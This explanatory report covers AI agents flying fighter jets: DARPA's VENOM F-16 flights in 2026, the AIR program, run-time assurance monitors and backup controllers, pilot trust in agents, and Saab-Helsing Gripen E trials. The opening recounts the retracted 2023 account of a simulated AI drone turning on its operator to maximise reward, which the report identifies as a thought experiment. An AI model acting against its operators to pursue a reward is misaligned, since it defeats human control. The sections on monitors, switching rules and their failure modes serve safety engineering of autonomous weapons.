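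Hamilton made the story sound like a real test when he said "We trained the system," according to the society's summary of the conference. On June 1, DroneXL's *AI drone turns on operator simulation* (2023) presented the story as a recent US military simulation, and similar versions spread quickly on social media. The next day, an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had conducted any such simulation, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).

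The society added a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the drone scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military. Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*. Full Fact was more cautious in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023). It could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but no evidence for the account remained once its original source had withdrawn it.

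The mistake began with Hamilton, but outlets made it much worse by repeating a secondhand summary as fact. Asking the Air Force before publication would probably have stopped it. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible. That is reasonable as a warning about rewards, but the story is not evidence of how any Air Force system has behaved.

### How run-time assurance works

A separate safety system does not depend on the agent having learned the correct behavior. Under a flowchart in Javorsek's slides, testers who cannot predict a system's behavior may proceed if physical limits can bound what it does, and they judge the risk from those limits. Otherwise, they should redesign the system or the test. Run-time assurance, such as the X-62A's automatic disconnects, is one way to create such limits.

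The method has four parts. The agent proposes a command, and a *monitor* predicts its effect. A *backup controller*, simple enough for engineers to verify, can return the aircraft to a safe condition. The *switching rule* determines when the backup's command replaces the agent's. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), the method is the same whether the main controller is a person, conventional software or AI.

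*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a rule for switching from an agent trained by reinforcement learning to a backup. At each step, a monitor uses a quantity's current value, rate of change and acceleration to predict its value one step later. If the prediction crosses a threshold, the backup takes over. The designers set the threshold well short of the point where the backup would need more control force than it has, because a backup that starts too late may be unable to recover.

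*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that run-time assurance requires more than an alarm. It recommends that developers report how quickly the system reacts, how often it recovers successfully and how many false alarms it raises. A monitor that constantly interrupts a good agent may keep the aircraft safe but prevent the agent from accomplishing much.

### An altitude floor

The rule for a minimum altitude shows why a monitor has to look ahead. In this illustration, an agent is diving at 200 meters per second, about 450 miles per hour, with its path 30 degrees below the horizon. The backup controller levels the jet with a 5 g pull-out. At constant speed, the jet follows approximately a circle of radius

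$$r = \frac{v^2}{g(n-1)} = \frac{200^2}{9.81 \times 4} \approx 1{,}020\ \text{m},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $n$ the load in g's. The formula subtracts 1 because one of the five g's only supports the jet's weight. Before its path is level, the jet loses

$$r(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 137\ \text{m}.$$

The pull-out starts after a delay because the monitor takes time to detect the danger, the jet may have to roll upright first, and the controls take time to respond. If the delay is one second, the jet drops another $200 \times \sin 30^\circ = 100$ meters. To protect a floor at 3,000 meters, the backup has to take over at 3,237 meters or higher.

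| Speed | Dive angle | Pull-out | Lost in pull-out | Lost in one-second delay | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 5 g | 137 m | 100 m | 237 m |
| 200 m/s | 30° | 4 g | 182 m | 100 m | 282 m |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 5 g | 307 m | 150 m | 457 m |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 5 g | 510 m | 173 m | 683 m |

A single trigger altitude would not work well for all these dives. A trigger set for the first dive would let the aircraft drop far below the floor in the steepest one, and raising it enough to prevent that would interrupt the agent 446 meters too early in the first. A real system also needs a margin for altimeter errors and for the time a pull-out takes to build up to 5 g.

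Many F-16s already have a similar automatic system to keep them from hitting the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes how the system compares the jet's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. If the VENOM jets have this system, leaving their core software unchanged presumably kept it in place.

The Guardrails software on the X-62A handled its altitude floor more gradually. It blended two commands according to the formula

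$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},$$

where $\lambda$ rose from near 0 toward 1 as the jet approached the limit. If the pilot commanded 1 g, the backup 5 g and $\lambda$ was 0.25, the jet would receive a command for 2 g. In the September 2024 flights, this kept the jet above a floor of 18,700 feet and left the pilot partly in control throughout. But it began to intervene rather far from the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing toward a limit, the jet bobbed up and down. Giving the backup more authority could reduce the bobbing, at the cost of the pilot's control.

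The same trade-off would apply to an AI agent. An agent that has never trained with such a system may also respond badly when its commands suddenly stop having their usual effect. Training the agent with the safety system switched on would reduce that risk, but the agent might then learn to rely on the system.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a weakness common to designs of this kind. They check whether the backup could still recover after the agent's next move, but ignore how the agent itself plans to recover. A monitor designed around a 5 g backup will therefore interrupt a dive even if the agent was about to make a safe 7 g pull-out.

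Run-time assurance can also fail along with the agent if both rely on the same faulty sensor. If the altimeter reads 300 meters too high, the monitor in the first example would act only after the jet had dropped below the altitude floor.

The published tests are close to VENOM's situation but don't quite match it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied run-time assurance to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. After the developers tuned the safety system, it prevented violations of the limits. The Guardrails flights used a real jet, but a human pilot gave the commands.

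For VENOM, the Air Force has said only that an agent's commands must not take the jet outside its flight envelope. A g limit can simply cap the command, reducing a requested 8 g to, say, 6 g. Such a cap would not enforce a minimum altitude or prevent collisions, because a jet can hit the ground or another aircraft at an ordinary speed and 1 g. The Air Force has not said how much of the protection against collisions is automatic and how much depends on the safety pilot.

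### What the pilot's body allows

McMullen's requirement that the agent not harm the pilot restricts maneuvers more than the airframe does. High g-forces drain blood from the head and can make a pilot lose consciousness. VENOM's hardware tests therefore also examined how to keep aggressive maneuvers within the pilot's physical limits.

A pilot who pulls the stick knows the g-load is coming and can tense up for it. When an agent is flying, the pilot may be looking down or have their head turned. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a helmet display from the research company SoarTech that showed the direction and strength of a maneuver seconds before it happened, with a voice warning if the predicted g's were too high. The warning was not fully working when pilots tried the display in virtual reality. SoarTech expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots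 feel the g's.

If an agent turns too hard, the safety pilot may lose consciousness before disconnecting it, and a single-seat VENOM jet has nobody else on board to take over. An automatic limit on g therefore has to take effect before the pilot needs to intervene.

Even a fully alert pilot takes time to notice a failure. In the 30-degree dive, the jet loses 100 meters of altitude every second. If the pilot studies a radar display for three seconds and needs one more to react, the jet drops 400 meters before the pull-out starts and 537 meters in all. The automatic system in the same example needed 237 meters.

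### How much pilots trust the agent

How closely pilots watch an agent depends partly on how much they trust it. Taylor borrows a definition of too much and too little trust that compares the agent's probability of success, the pilot's own, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's. If the agent would handle a situation correctly 80 percent of the time and the pilot 90 percent, but the pilot believes the agent's figure is 95 percent, the pilot trusts it too much and will leave it in control when taking over would be better. If the agent's figure is actually 98 percent but the pilot believes it is 70 percent, the pilot trusts it too little and will take over too often.

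Automation that usually works encourages pilots to rely on it too much. A review of aviation research by the Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, lists over-reliance, disengagement and reduced awareness of the situation among the known problems with automation. An agent that fails once in 10,000 fights is hard to supervise because the pilot may never see it fail in training.

SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's research on trust, working with the University of Iowa, Collins Aerospace and Raytheon, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust*. Pilots who tried SoarTech's display liked an indicator that showed whether the agent was winning or on the defensive. It was harder to provide an estimate of the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, because the estimate was useful only if it was reliable.

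In a University of Iowa study using real flights, nine pilots managed a mission while an agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*). The first author is apparently the Patrick Highland who took over AIR in 2026. The researchers inferred trust from how often pilots disconnected the agent, how often they looked over to check on it and how hard they were working. These measures agreed with the pilots' own ratings, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the pilots trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

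Measuring behavior is sensible because people's stated trust can be a poor guide to what they do. In a separate USAARL experiment, 17 military aviators did several simulated flying tasks at once, and their stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how much they used it.

A later experiment, partly funded by ACE, tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the agent and their other tasks. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tracked pilots' eyes and heads during live combat maneuvers with and without the system. With it on, the pilots did their other tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload. However, the agents only appeared to control the aircraft, so the experiment did not measure how pilots respond to a real agent's mistakes. Higher trust makes a flight safer only if the agent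 is trustworthy, and Taylor notes that a good display must sometimes lead the pilot to trust the agent less.

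## The first VENOM flights, June and July 2026

DARPA and the Air Force announced the first VENOM flights in separate releases on July 16, 2026. According to the Air Force's release, by King, pilots began flying the modified F-16s in June to make sure that the aircraft worked properly and safely with the added equipment. The team then moved on in July to flights with an AI agent in control.

### Checking the jet in June

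The check flights came first because a safety pilot who uses the switch to disconnect a misbehaving agent needs an aircraft that handles like any other F-16. The VENOM kit adds hardware, software and an auto-throttle, and a fault in any of them could affect the jet even with no agent running.

The only June flight with a public date was on June 26, when a test pilot named Stevens took off from Eglin in a modified jet. King calls the pilot Tim in the text of the release and Ted in its photo captions.

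June 26 may also have been the day of VENOM's maiden flight. The Aviationist says Air Force photographs of a VENOM takeoff show the maiden flight, while the Air Force's captions for June 26 mention only "a test flight". If those photographs were taken on June 26, an agent first flew the jet 5 to 20 days after its maiden flight. That would be quick, but the team had already spent months on the ground connecting the software to the aircraft.

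### Handing over control in July

On the first AI-controlled flight, the test pilot took off, gave control to the software and later took it back to land, according to Aerospace America, whose one-sentence account is the fullest. While the software was flying, the pilot also had to make sure the flight met its test objectives.

Svan, reporting for Stars and Stripes, adds that the AI operated the jet for most of the flight. He attributes this to the Air Force and DARPA, but neither release contains it, so it may have come from a spokesperson. The claim is plausible but loose. On a one-hour flight, it would mean at least 30 minutes of AI control, either in one stretch or in short runs like those on Kendall's flight. The description would fit either steady flight or hard turns.

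More than one such flight had probably taken place before the announcement. King writes of pilots monitoring the agents "during these flights", and DARPA said the testing was still under way.

### How many of the six jets flew

At least one of the six jets had flown by July 16, but no published evidence shows that all six had. DARPA's release describes one F-16, "one of a group" that the program had converted. The Aviationist calls it the first modified jet to fly. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) also refers to one jet completing a sortie, and Defense Daily's *USAF F-16 VENOM Aircraft To Enter DARPA’s Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements Program* describes tests with one aircraft from the group.

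The larger number seems to come from an ambiguous plural. Describing check flights, King wrote that "these modified F-16s began flights in June", which would be true of two jets or six. Svan's article introduces the program's six F-16s and then states that "the jets" flew for the first time in June. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), a summary of Svan's article, also turns the check flights into AI flights, stating that six modified F-16s "now fly with autonomy software".

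King's use of the plural could still mean that two or more jets made check flights in June, but there is evidence of only one flying under AI control. Each of the others would need its own ground tests and check flights before an agent could fly it, so the number of jets that have completed these steps affects how soon the program can fly several together under AI control.

### What DARPA and the Air Force did not publish

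Neither agency published the maneuvers the agent flew, the number of sorties or the minutes under AI control. They also did not say whether a pilot had to step in or whether an automatic limit blocked a command. They published no comparison with a human pilot, and DARPA would not name the companies that built the agents.

The omission of the maneuvers matters most for judging the agent's skill. A gentle 2 g turn would be enough to show that the agent's commands reached the controls. Hard turns at changing speeds would be a much better test of its skill, because errors in the training simulator have larger effects in such turns.

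The type of agent that flew in July is also unknown. DARPA had trained agents through thousands of hours of simulation, according to Aerospace America, but the July agent could have been a combat agent or something much simpler that the team used to check the equipment. An ordinary program that held altitude and made a few turns could have tested most of the same connections, so the flight can't be credited to any particular training method.

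Nobody outside the program can estimate how reliable the agent was without knowing the number of flights and interventions. Even if the pilot had never stepped in during five flights, the true chance of an intervention on each flight could still be as high as 45 percent, by the calculation used earlier for the X-62A.

Secrecy may explain why the agencies withheld the maneuvers, but it is less likely to explain why they withheld the number of flights, since the Air Force has published such figures for the X-62A, including ACE's 21 flights. It released those totals months after the flying, when the test series was complete. In mid-July 2026 the VENOM team had been flying with an agent for at most two weeks, and its totals were probably small. The agencies also didn't compare the agent with a human pilot, which is the least surprising gap because they did not report any task on which the two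 could have competed.

### The claim of a historic milestone

In a subheading, DARPA calls the flights a "historic VENOM milestone". By then, AI agents had been flying an F-16-derived jet for three and a half years, against increasingly realistic opponents.

| Date | Aircraft | Opponent | Agent's information about the opponent | Published number of flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated | Simulated | 12, by two programs |
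| September 2023 | X-62A | F-16 with a human pilot | Position sent by the opponent | Part of ACE's 21 |
| April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 jet trainer acting as a target | Live infrared sensor data | 8 |
| July 2026 | VENOM F-16 | None reported | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

As far as anyone outside the program can tell, the July flights were the least demanding on the list for the agent. They were new because of the aircraft used.

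Valpiani argued in Aerospace America that this was new. Agents on the VENOM jets would have the same sensors, handling and communications as the rest of the F-16 fleet. They would also use the same "weapons flyout models", the calculations that predict how a missile would fly after launch. Valpiani called this "a sea change" because earlier research had always used some simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences.

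The argument is good. Suppose an agent makes a hard turn that puts its opponent outside the radar's view. If the opponent is transmitting its exact position, as in 2023, the turn does no harm, and engineers never learn that the agent has a bad habit. On a jet that depends on its own radar, the agent would lose track of the opponent, and the engineers could add that situation to its training. DARPA has put more than $132 million into AIR and spent just over three years developing and installing the kit, so it evidently considers access to realistic conditions worth a lot of money and time.

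Three features of the VENOM jets are supposed to be new: the type of aircraft, the sensors and a modification that engineers can repeat. The claim about the aircraft type is the best supported, because the VENOM jets are of a type that squadrons fly, while the X-62A is one of a kind. Valpiani calls them "operationally representative aircraft", which is more accurate than the release's "standard operational fleet aircraft" because the six jets carry special test equipment.

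Saab and the German company Helsing first let an AI agent fly a Gripen E, the current Swedish fighter, in May 2025, more than a year before the VENOM flights. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that agents trained in simulation were flying the Gripen E in trials of combat beyond visual range. It is therefore doubtful that the VENOM flight was, as AlgeriaTech described it, the first time an AI agent had piloted a standard fighter from an operational fleet. DARPA did not claim a world first in its release.

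The X-62A's infrared intercepts in April 2026 weaken the claim about sensors. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in those flights, part of a test program called HAVE HEAT, a sensor pod tracked the T-38 and passed its data straight to the agent. The Air Force did not announce the flights until August 4, after Valpiani's interview.

A VENOM jet has a built-in radar and warning receivers, so it still offers an agent more than a single pod does. That advantage over the X-62A may shrink, because the Air Force plans to give the X-62A a radar too. Nobody has reported that the agent used the VENOM jet's sensors in July, so their value to an agent is untested as far as is publicly known. DARPA's team had automated the sensors, but an agent can fly turns and climbs without looking for another aircraft.

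Engineers designed the kit to be installed on more than one jet, which was not possible with the special equipment the X-62A had accumulated over decades. DARPA's subheading credits the milestone with "scalable" development, which is a reasonable hope for six jets, but one aircraft flying under AI control does not yet show that jets fitted with the kit behave alike. A better test would be to load the same agent into a second VENOM jet and see whether it flies the same way without further adjustment.

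Comments from several people in the program suggest that the flights were a first check of equipment. Stevens spoke of crossing a "starting line". Terry Wilson, the deputy program manager, looked forward to moving the program's capabilities "out of simulation and into the sky", as if most of that work still lay ahead. According to Aerospace America, the agents would face harder scenarios, starting with dogfights, once they had demonstrated basic flight operations. Valpiani said in DARPA's release that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

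This kind of check is still useful because the agent's commands had to pass through new equipment to the F-16's controls, and the pilot had to be able to hand over control in the air and take it back. Simulators and ground tests could make success likely, but they could not replace the flight. The result does not show whether the agent could find an opponent, outmaneuver one or decide when to attack.

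No opponent took part in any flight the agencies described, so Highland, the incoming manager of AIR, went too far in saying that the flights gave "an early glimpse" of how agents may transform air warfare. "Milestone" is fair in the sense that the program had to complete these flights before it could take the next step. "Historic" better describes the X-62A flights of December 2022, because until then it was uncertain whether an agent trained in simulation could control a full-size fighter.

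### Errors in the coverage

A jet fitted with the VENOM Autonomy Kit still needs a person to fly it unless it also has an agent, the trained AI pilot. Some news outlets confused the kit with the agent. The Debrief's *After Surviving a Dogfight in a Test Aircraft, DARPA’s VENOM AI-Controlled Pilot* describes the kit as the "specific AI pilot" in the F-16.

The same article says the same AI software flew the X-62A in a dogfight "just months" before. The dogfights with a piloted F-16 took place in September 2023, nearly three years earlier. There is also no public evidence that the software is the same, because DARPA has not identified the VENOM agents. They could be descendants of ACE's agents, new designs or a mixture.

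Some coverage could also lead readers to believe that the jet was uncrewed or that the AI handled the takeoff. *États-Unis : un F-16 de combat piloté par l'intelligence artificielle réussit son vol* (Noude, 2026) opens with an F-16 that took off without any human holding the controls for most of the flight. The next sentence mentions a test pilot in the cockpit, but the opening makes it easy to miss that this pilot flew the takeoff by hand. The Debrief's phrase "fully AI-controlled" could mislead readers in the same way. AlgeriaTech made other mistakes, but it correctly warned readers that "pilotless fighter jet" would overstate what happened.

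Neither release reports a dogfight by a VENOM jet. The confusion probably comes from DARPA mentioning the X-62A's dogfights and the VENOM flight in the same sentence. The Debrief's headline also joins the two, as if one AI pilot had survived a dogfight and then moved to a new aircraft.

The dates are often wrong as well. The first AI-controlled flight was announced on July 16, which AlgeriaTech gives as the date of the flight itself. Aerospace America places the flight earlier in the month. The X-62A's dogfight flights took place seven months before the Air Force and DARPA disclosed them in April 2024, but Svan and AlgeriaTech date the dogfight to that April. The X-62A is a rebuilt F-16D, but AlgeriaTech describes it as "built from the ground up" for AI tests, which makes the step from the X-62A to VENOM look larger than it was.

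Stevens, the pilot, used his most quoted phrase, "a monumental milestone," to describe the first flight of any complex test program, with or without AI. AlgeriaTech also changes the meaning of this phrase by presenting it as his verdict on the AI-controlled flight.

The official record of one photograph, by King (2026), in *VENOM*, shows that the photographer took it on June 26 and that the Air Force posted it on July 16, alongside the news of the AI flights. Another released image, which shows a VENOM jet in the air, has a number that also begins with the date June 26. It most likely shows a pilot flying the modified jet during the June checks, since the release places the first flights with an agent in July. King's caption, "autonomous systems testing June 2026", could suggest that an agent was already flying.

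### The OECD's hazard listing

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm or possible harm from AI. It lists the VENOM tests as a "hazard" in *AI-Controlled F-16s Begin Autonomous Flight Testing Under DARPA VENOM Program*. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, while an "incident" is one in which an AI system has caused harm.

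The entry lists possible injury or death in combat, escalation of war, and human rights violations if a machine makes lethal decisions by itself. It also notes that nobody had reported any harm or malfunction at Eglin. The classification is therefore based on what armed forces might later do with the technology, and it would apply to almost any test of AI in a combat aircraft.

An AI system wrote the entry's summary and its reasons, and the OECD attaches a notice that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, so the listing is not an OECD finding that the tests were dangerous. The entry's description of the F-16 as performing "autonomous combat flight tasks" goes beyond anything in the releases. The absence of a reported malfunction is weak evidence that the tests were trouble-free, because the agencies did not publish their record of interventions.

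### Flights since July

As of early December 2026, no published report or announcement described a specific VENOM flight after those of June and July. Highland told Shephard of a plan for flights by several jets, but that is not evidence that any had taken place. Aviation Week's September report of routine mock dogfights is not evidence of later VENOM flights either, because it concerned the field in general.

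The team may well have kept flying without announcing it. The Air Force took more than three months to disclose the X-62A's April 2026 intercepts and seven months to disclose the 2023 dogfights. If VENOM's next results take as long, flights from autumn 2026 might not become public until spring 2027.

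## From dogfights to combat beyond visual range, from July 2026

The VENOM jets now support AIR, DARPA's program on air combat beyond visual range. DARPA invited proposals for AIR in late 2022, shortly before AI agents first flew a full-size fighter, the X-62A.

### What AIR is meant to produce

In the solicitation, DARPA asked for AI that could fly live missions with several aircraft, both to attack enemy aircraft and to defend against them, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability*. DARPA planned a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30. It wanted teams cleared for highly classified work, which helps explain why so little about the results is public.

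DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. The first is to build fast, accurate models, which are software that predicts how something such as a radar, a missile or an enemy pilot behaves. These models are meant to "capture uncertainty" and improve automatically with more data.

Simulation speed matters because agents learn from enormous numbers of simulated fights. Engineers can speed up a detailed simulation by training a neural network to imitate it, but the network will be inaccurate in situations that were rare in its training data.

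That is one reason a model should represent its uncertainty. Suppose it predicts that a missile fired from a certain position has a 60 percent chance of hitting. If the model is based on plenty of flight data, the true figure might lie between 55 and 65 percent. If it is based on very little, the range might be 30 to 90 percent. An agent trained on the single figure may rely on shots that work only because the model is wrong. If engineers instead vary the figure across the whole range from one practice fight to the next, the agent has to find tactics that work even when the missile performs badly. Recordings from the VENOM jets could then narrow the range. DARPA has not published its contractors' methods, so this is only one way to meet the requirement.

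The second area is agents that fight as a team. On its AIR page, DARPA describes the goal as "real-time distributed autonomous tactical execution". "Distributed" means that each aircraft can make its own decisions rather than getting them all from one central computer. Aircraft need this ability because an enemy can jam the radio links between them.

DARPA has confirmed few of the companies involved. Trimble reports in *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* that EpiSci and PhysicsAI, which had both supplied agents to ACE, won a place as a team. Shephard's *BAE Systems wins $4 million in DARPA cash for AI programme* reports that BAE Systems received the money for the first phase and planned to work on the problems of speed and data volume in AI air combat. DARPA had expected to make about six awards, so there are probably other contractors.

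The solicitation set aside $30 million for the first phase and $40 million for the second. Aerospace America reported from budget documents that DARPA had invested more than $132 million by July 2026, nearly twice the original total. The contractors did not necessarily overspend, since the $70 million was for their awards and the larger figure may include work on the aircraft. HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, a summary of DARPA's budget plans, lists integrating F-16 testbeds among AIR's tasks for 2025.

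### Why distance makes the fight harder

In a gun fight, a pilot or an agent learns within about a second whether a shot hit, but a missile can take more than a minute to reach its target. For example, suppose a missile averages 1,000 meters per second and its target is 60 kilometers away at launch. If the target keeps approaching at 300 meters per second, the missile reaches it after 46 seconds and 46 kilometers. If the target instead turns around at launch and flees at the same speed, the missile needs 86 seconds and 86 kilometers, so it may run out of energy first.

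Whether the shot was a good decision therefore depends on what the opponent and the agent do next. The agent may need to keep its radar on the target to update its missile while avoiding an incoming missile.

Delays like these are a problem for reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin's 2020 dogfighting agent used a discount factor of 0.99 at 50 steps a second. At that rate, a reward 46 seconds ahead would keep about one ten-billionth of its weight, and the agent would in effect ignore it. If an agent with the same discount factor made its tactical choices once a second, the reward would keep 63 percent of its weight. But the agent would also make 46 choices between launch and impact, and it would have to learn which of them mattered.

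Information about a target's position also becomes less accurate with distance. A one-degree error in the target's direction shifts its estimated position by 35 feet at a range of 2,000 feet, but by about 3,700 feet at 40 miles. Old data adds to the error, because a jet flying at 300 meters per second travels 1.5 kilometers in the five seconds after a radar update.

### Deciding with incomplete information

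Mathematicians call a task of this kind a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The agent cannot see the true state $s$ of the fight, so it works with a *belief* $b(s)$, the probability it gives to each possible state. After it takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Here $T$ is the chance that state $s$ turns into state $s'$ after the action, and $O$ is the chance of receiving the observation if $s'$ is the true state. The sum predicts how the fight has changed, and $O$ then corrects that prediction using the new observation.

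When the hidden fact does not change, only the correction is needed, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent thinks a radar contact is 30 percent likely to be a decoy. It then receives a signal that 80 percent of decoys give but only 20 percent of real aircraft. Out of 1,000 such contacts, 300 would be decoys and 240 of those would give the signal, as would 140 of the 700 real aircraft. The chance that this contact is a decoy is now

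$$P(\text{decoy} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The signal has more than doubled the probability of a decoy, but a decoy is still far from certain, because real aircraft are more common than decoys and sometimes give the same signal.

An agent whose neural network has a memory of earlier observations can learn to behave as if it were calculating this explicitly, provided the signals in training are about as reliable as those in flight.

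An enemy who knows what the agent looks for could break that condition by making real aircraft imitate decoys. If 60 percent of real aircraft gave the signal instead of 20 percent, the probability that an aircraft giving it was a decoy would be 36 percent. An agent trained on the old figures would still estimate 63 percent and might ignore an aircraft that was about to attack it.

A good agent also has to know when to look again before acting. Say that in a practice fight it earns 10 points for hitting a real aircraft with a simulated missile and loses 4 for firing one at a decoy. If the chance of a decoy is 63 percent, firing is worth about 1.2 points on average. A second, independent look has a 42 percent chance of not giving the decoy signal. If it doesn't, the chance of a decoy falls back to 30 percent and firing is worth 5.8 points. If it does, the chance rises to 87 percent and the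 agent should hold its fire. Looking first is therefore worth about 2.4 points on average, twice as much as firing at once. It is the better choice unless the delay loses the agent more than about 1.3 points, which it easily could if the opponent uses the time to shoot. An agent with perfect information, like those on the X-62A in 2023, never faces this choice and so cannot learn to make it.

Wingmen provide more observations, but they also introduce new mistakes. If one jet reports a probable decoy and a second jet passes the report back as its own finding, the first may count the same evidence twice and raise its confidence from 63 to 87 percent without any new evidence. Agents therefore need to track where shared information came from.

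The agents also have to divide up their targets. If two agents each pick one of two opponents at random, half the time they pick the same one and leave the other free to attack. With four agents and four opponents, the chance that random choices cover all four is only 9 percent. Human pilots solve this with agreed roles and radio calls. A team of agents needs an equivalent that still works when a message arrives late or not at all.

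### The planned test sequence

Valpiani, then AIR's manager, laid out the campaign to Aerospace America in July 2026. It follows roughly the order in which human pilots train.

| Step | Aircraft | Pairs that could collide | What the step adds |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Basic fighter maneuvers | 2 | 1 | Hard maneuvering against an opponent in an operational type of jet |
| One against one at growing distance | 2 | 1 | Uncertain tracks, missiles and delayed results |
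| Two against two | 4 | 6 | Communication with a wingman and a choice of targets |
| Four against four | 8 | 28 | Coordination of a whole formation |

This order separates problems that would be hard to tell apart if they all came at once. If an agent flying alone loses a long-range fight, it probably has a problem with its sensors or timing. If it wins alone but loses with a wingman, engineers can look at the coordination.

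The first step differs from ACE in that, according to Valpiani, the agents will have the same limits on their knowledge as human pilots. In a dogfight, pilots rely heavily on their eyes and look over their shoulders at opponents that the forward-facing radar cannot detect. An agent can track those opponents only if the jet carries suitable cameras or the opponent transmits its position. DARPA has not said how the VENOM agents will do it. If the opponent transmits its position, as in 2023, the agents will again have some of the perfect information that the program is supposed to do without. The radar will matter more once the distances grow.

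Valpiani said fighting two against two adds "a whole extra degree of complexity". An agent has to stay out of its wingman's way, manage its weapons and follow safety and training rules while the formation changes. The Air Force has already worked on enforcing such rules with software. Ryan reports that in April 2026, during a program called HAVE HOLIDAYS, engineers put an outside developer's agent on the X-62A and evaluated rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

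According to Valpiani, new pilots need perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four combat. That takes eight aircraft, and VENOM has six jets, so the program cannot put an agent in every one. It could simulate some of the aircraft or fly four agents against four human pilots in ordinary F-16s, which would be the more informative test.

Valpiani also plans electronic warfare and engagements with simulated missiles "at some point". Jamming can hide an aircraft, create a false one or cut the link between wingmen, which makes all the earlier problems worse. Engineers would learn most by repeating scenarios the agents had already mastered, this time with jamming.

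When weapons are simulated, software calculates where a missile would have gone and whether it would have hit, so the outcome of a practice fight depends partly on a model of the missile. If that model gives missiles too much range, agents will learn to fire too early, and more flights scored with the same model won't reveal the mistake. Human pilots have the same limitation in training, but they can also draw on results from live firings and their knowledge of the weapon, while an agent has only what was in its training.

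Valpiani called the campaign "really kind of the final step in proving out the technology", which is too optimistic if proof means readiness for war. Even a four-against-four fight at Eglin would involve simulated missiles, and the opponents would follow peacetime safety rules, though it would be far more realistic than anything ACE flew.

### Timing and progress

Highland took over AIR soon after joining DARPA in June 2026. In DARPA's July release, Highland described an opportunity to create "dominant autonomy" for combat between formations beyond visual range but gave no dates. The clearest public schedule is in Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* (August 19), which reports that testing will expand from single jets to several over the next 12 to 24 months, or by August 2028 at the latest.

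This schedule may run past AIR's original four-year term. Proposals were due in March 2023, so the term would end in March 2027 at the earliest. If contracts began a year later, it would end in spring 2028, and even that might not leave time for the whole sequence, because the first modified jet flew only in June 2026.

DARPA's *Patrick Highland* profile lists putting "super intelligence" on future autonomous aircraft among Highland's research interests. That goes beyond AIR's published steps, which require agents that can do what a trained fighter pilot does.

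As of early December 2026, neither DARPA nor the Air Force had announced a dogfight by a VENOM jet, the first step in Valpiani's sequence.

### The Gripen E flights

Saab and Helsing flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, on the Gripen E in May and June 2025 and went straight to combat beyond visual range. Centaur took control of the jet over the Baltic Sea, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time, as in VENOM. The agent maneuvered the jet and told the pilot when to fire, Helsing (2025) reports.

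Saab (2025) counts three flights, starting on May 28. On the third, on June 3, Centaur faced a Gripen D with a human pilot. It used sensor data to track the other jet, and the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles. For some runs, the team switched off the command-and-control data, which gives a fighter a wider picture of the battle from outside sources. Those runs directly tested the kind of uncertainty AIR is meant to address, because the agent could no longer rely on information from beyond its own aircraft.

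Accounts differ on the first two flights. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) describes them as simulator runs. But Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* reports that Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programs, said a Gripen E took off with the agent on board on May 28. The most likely explanation is that the jet was real on all three flights and its opponent was simulated on the first two.

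Like Heron's agent in 2020, Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, and it trained through self-play. Helsing says Centaur can gain decades of simulated combat experience in 24 hours. It also says Centaur has "human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft on complex missions, but outsiders cannot check this because neither company published a score against the Gripen D. Even a published score would be weak evidence, since it would cover only one series of fights on one day.

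Saab and Helsing went from the idea to live flights in less than six months, while DARPA spent just over three years on the VENOM kit. Much of the difference comes from the aircraft. The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from the functions that keep it flying, as AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) explains, so engineers could load an agent without endangering the flight controls. The F-16 dates from the 1970s, and VENOM had to add equipment to get a similar separation.

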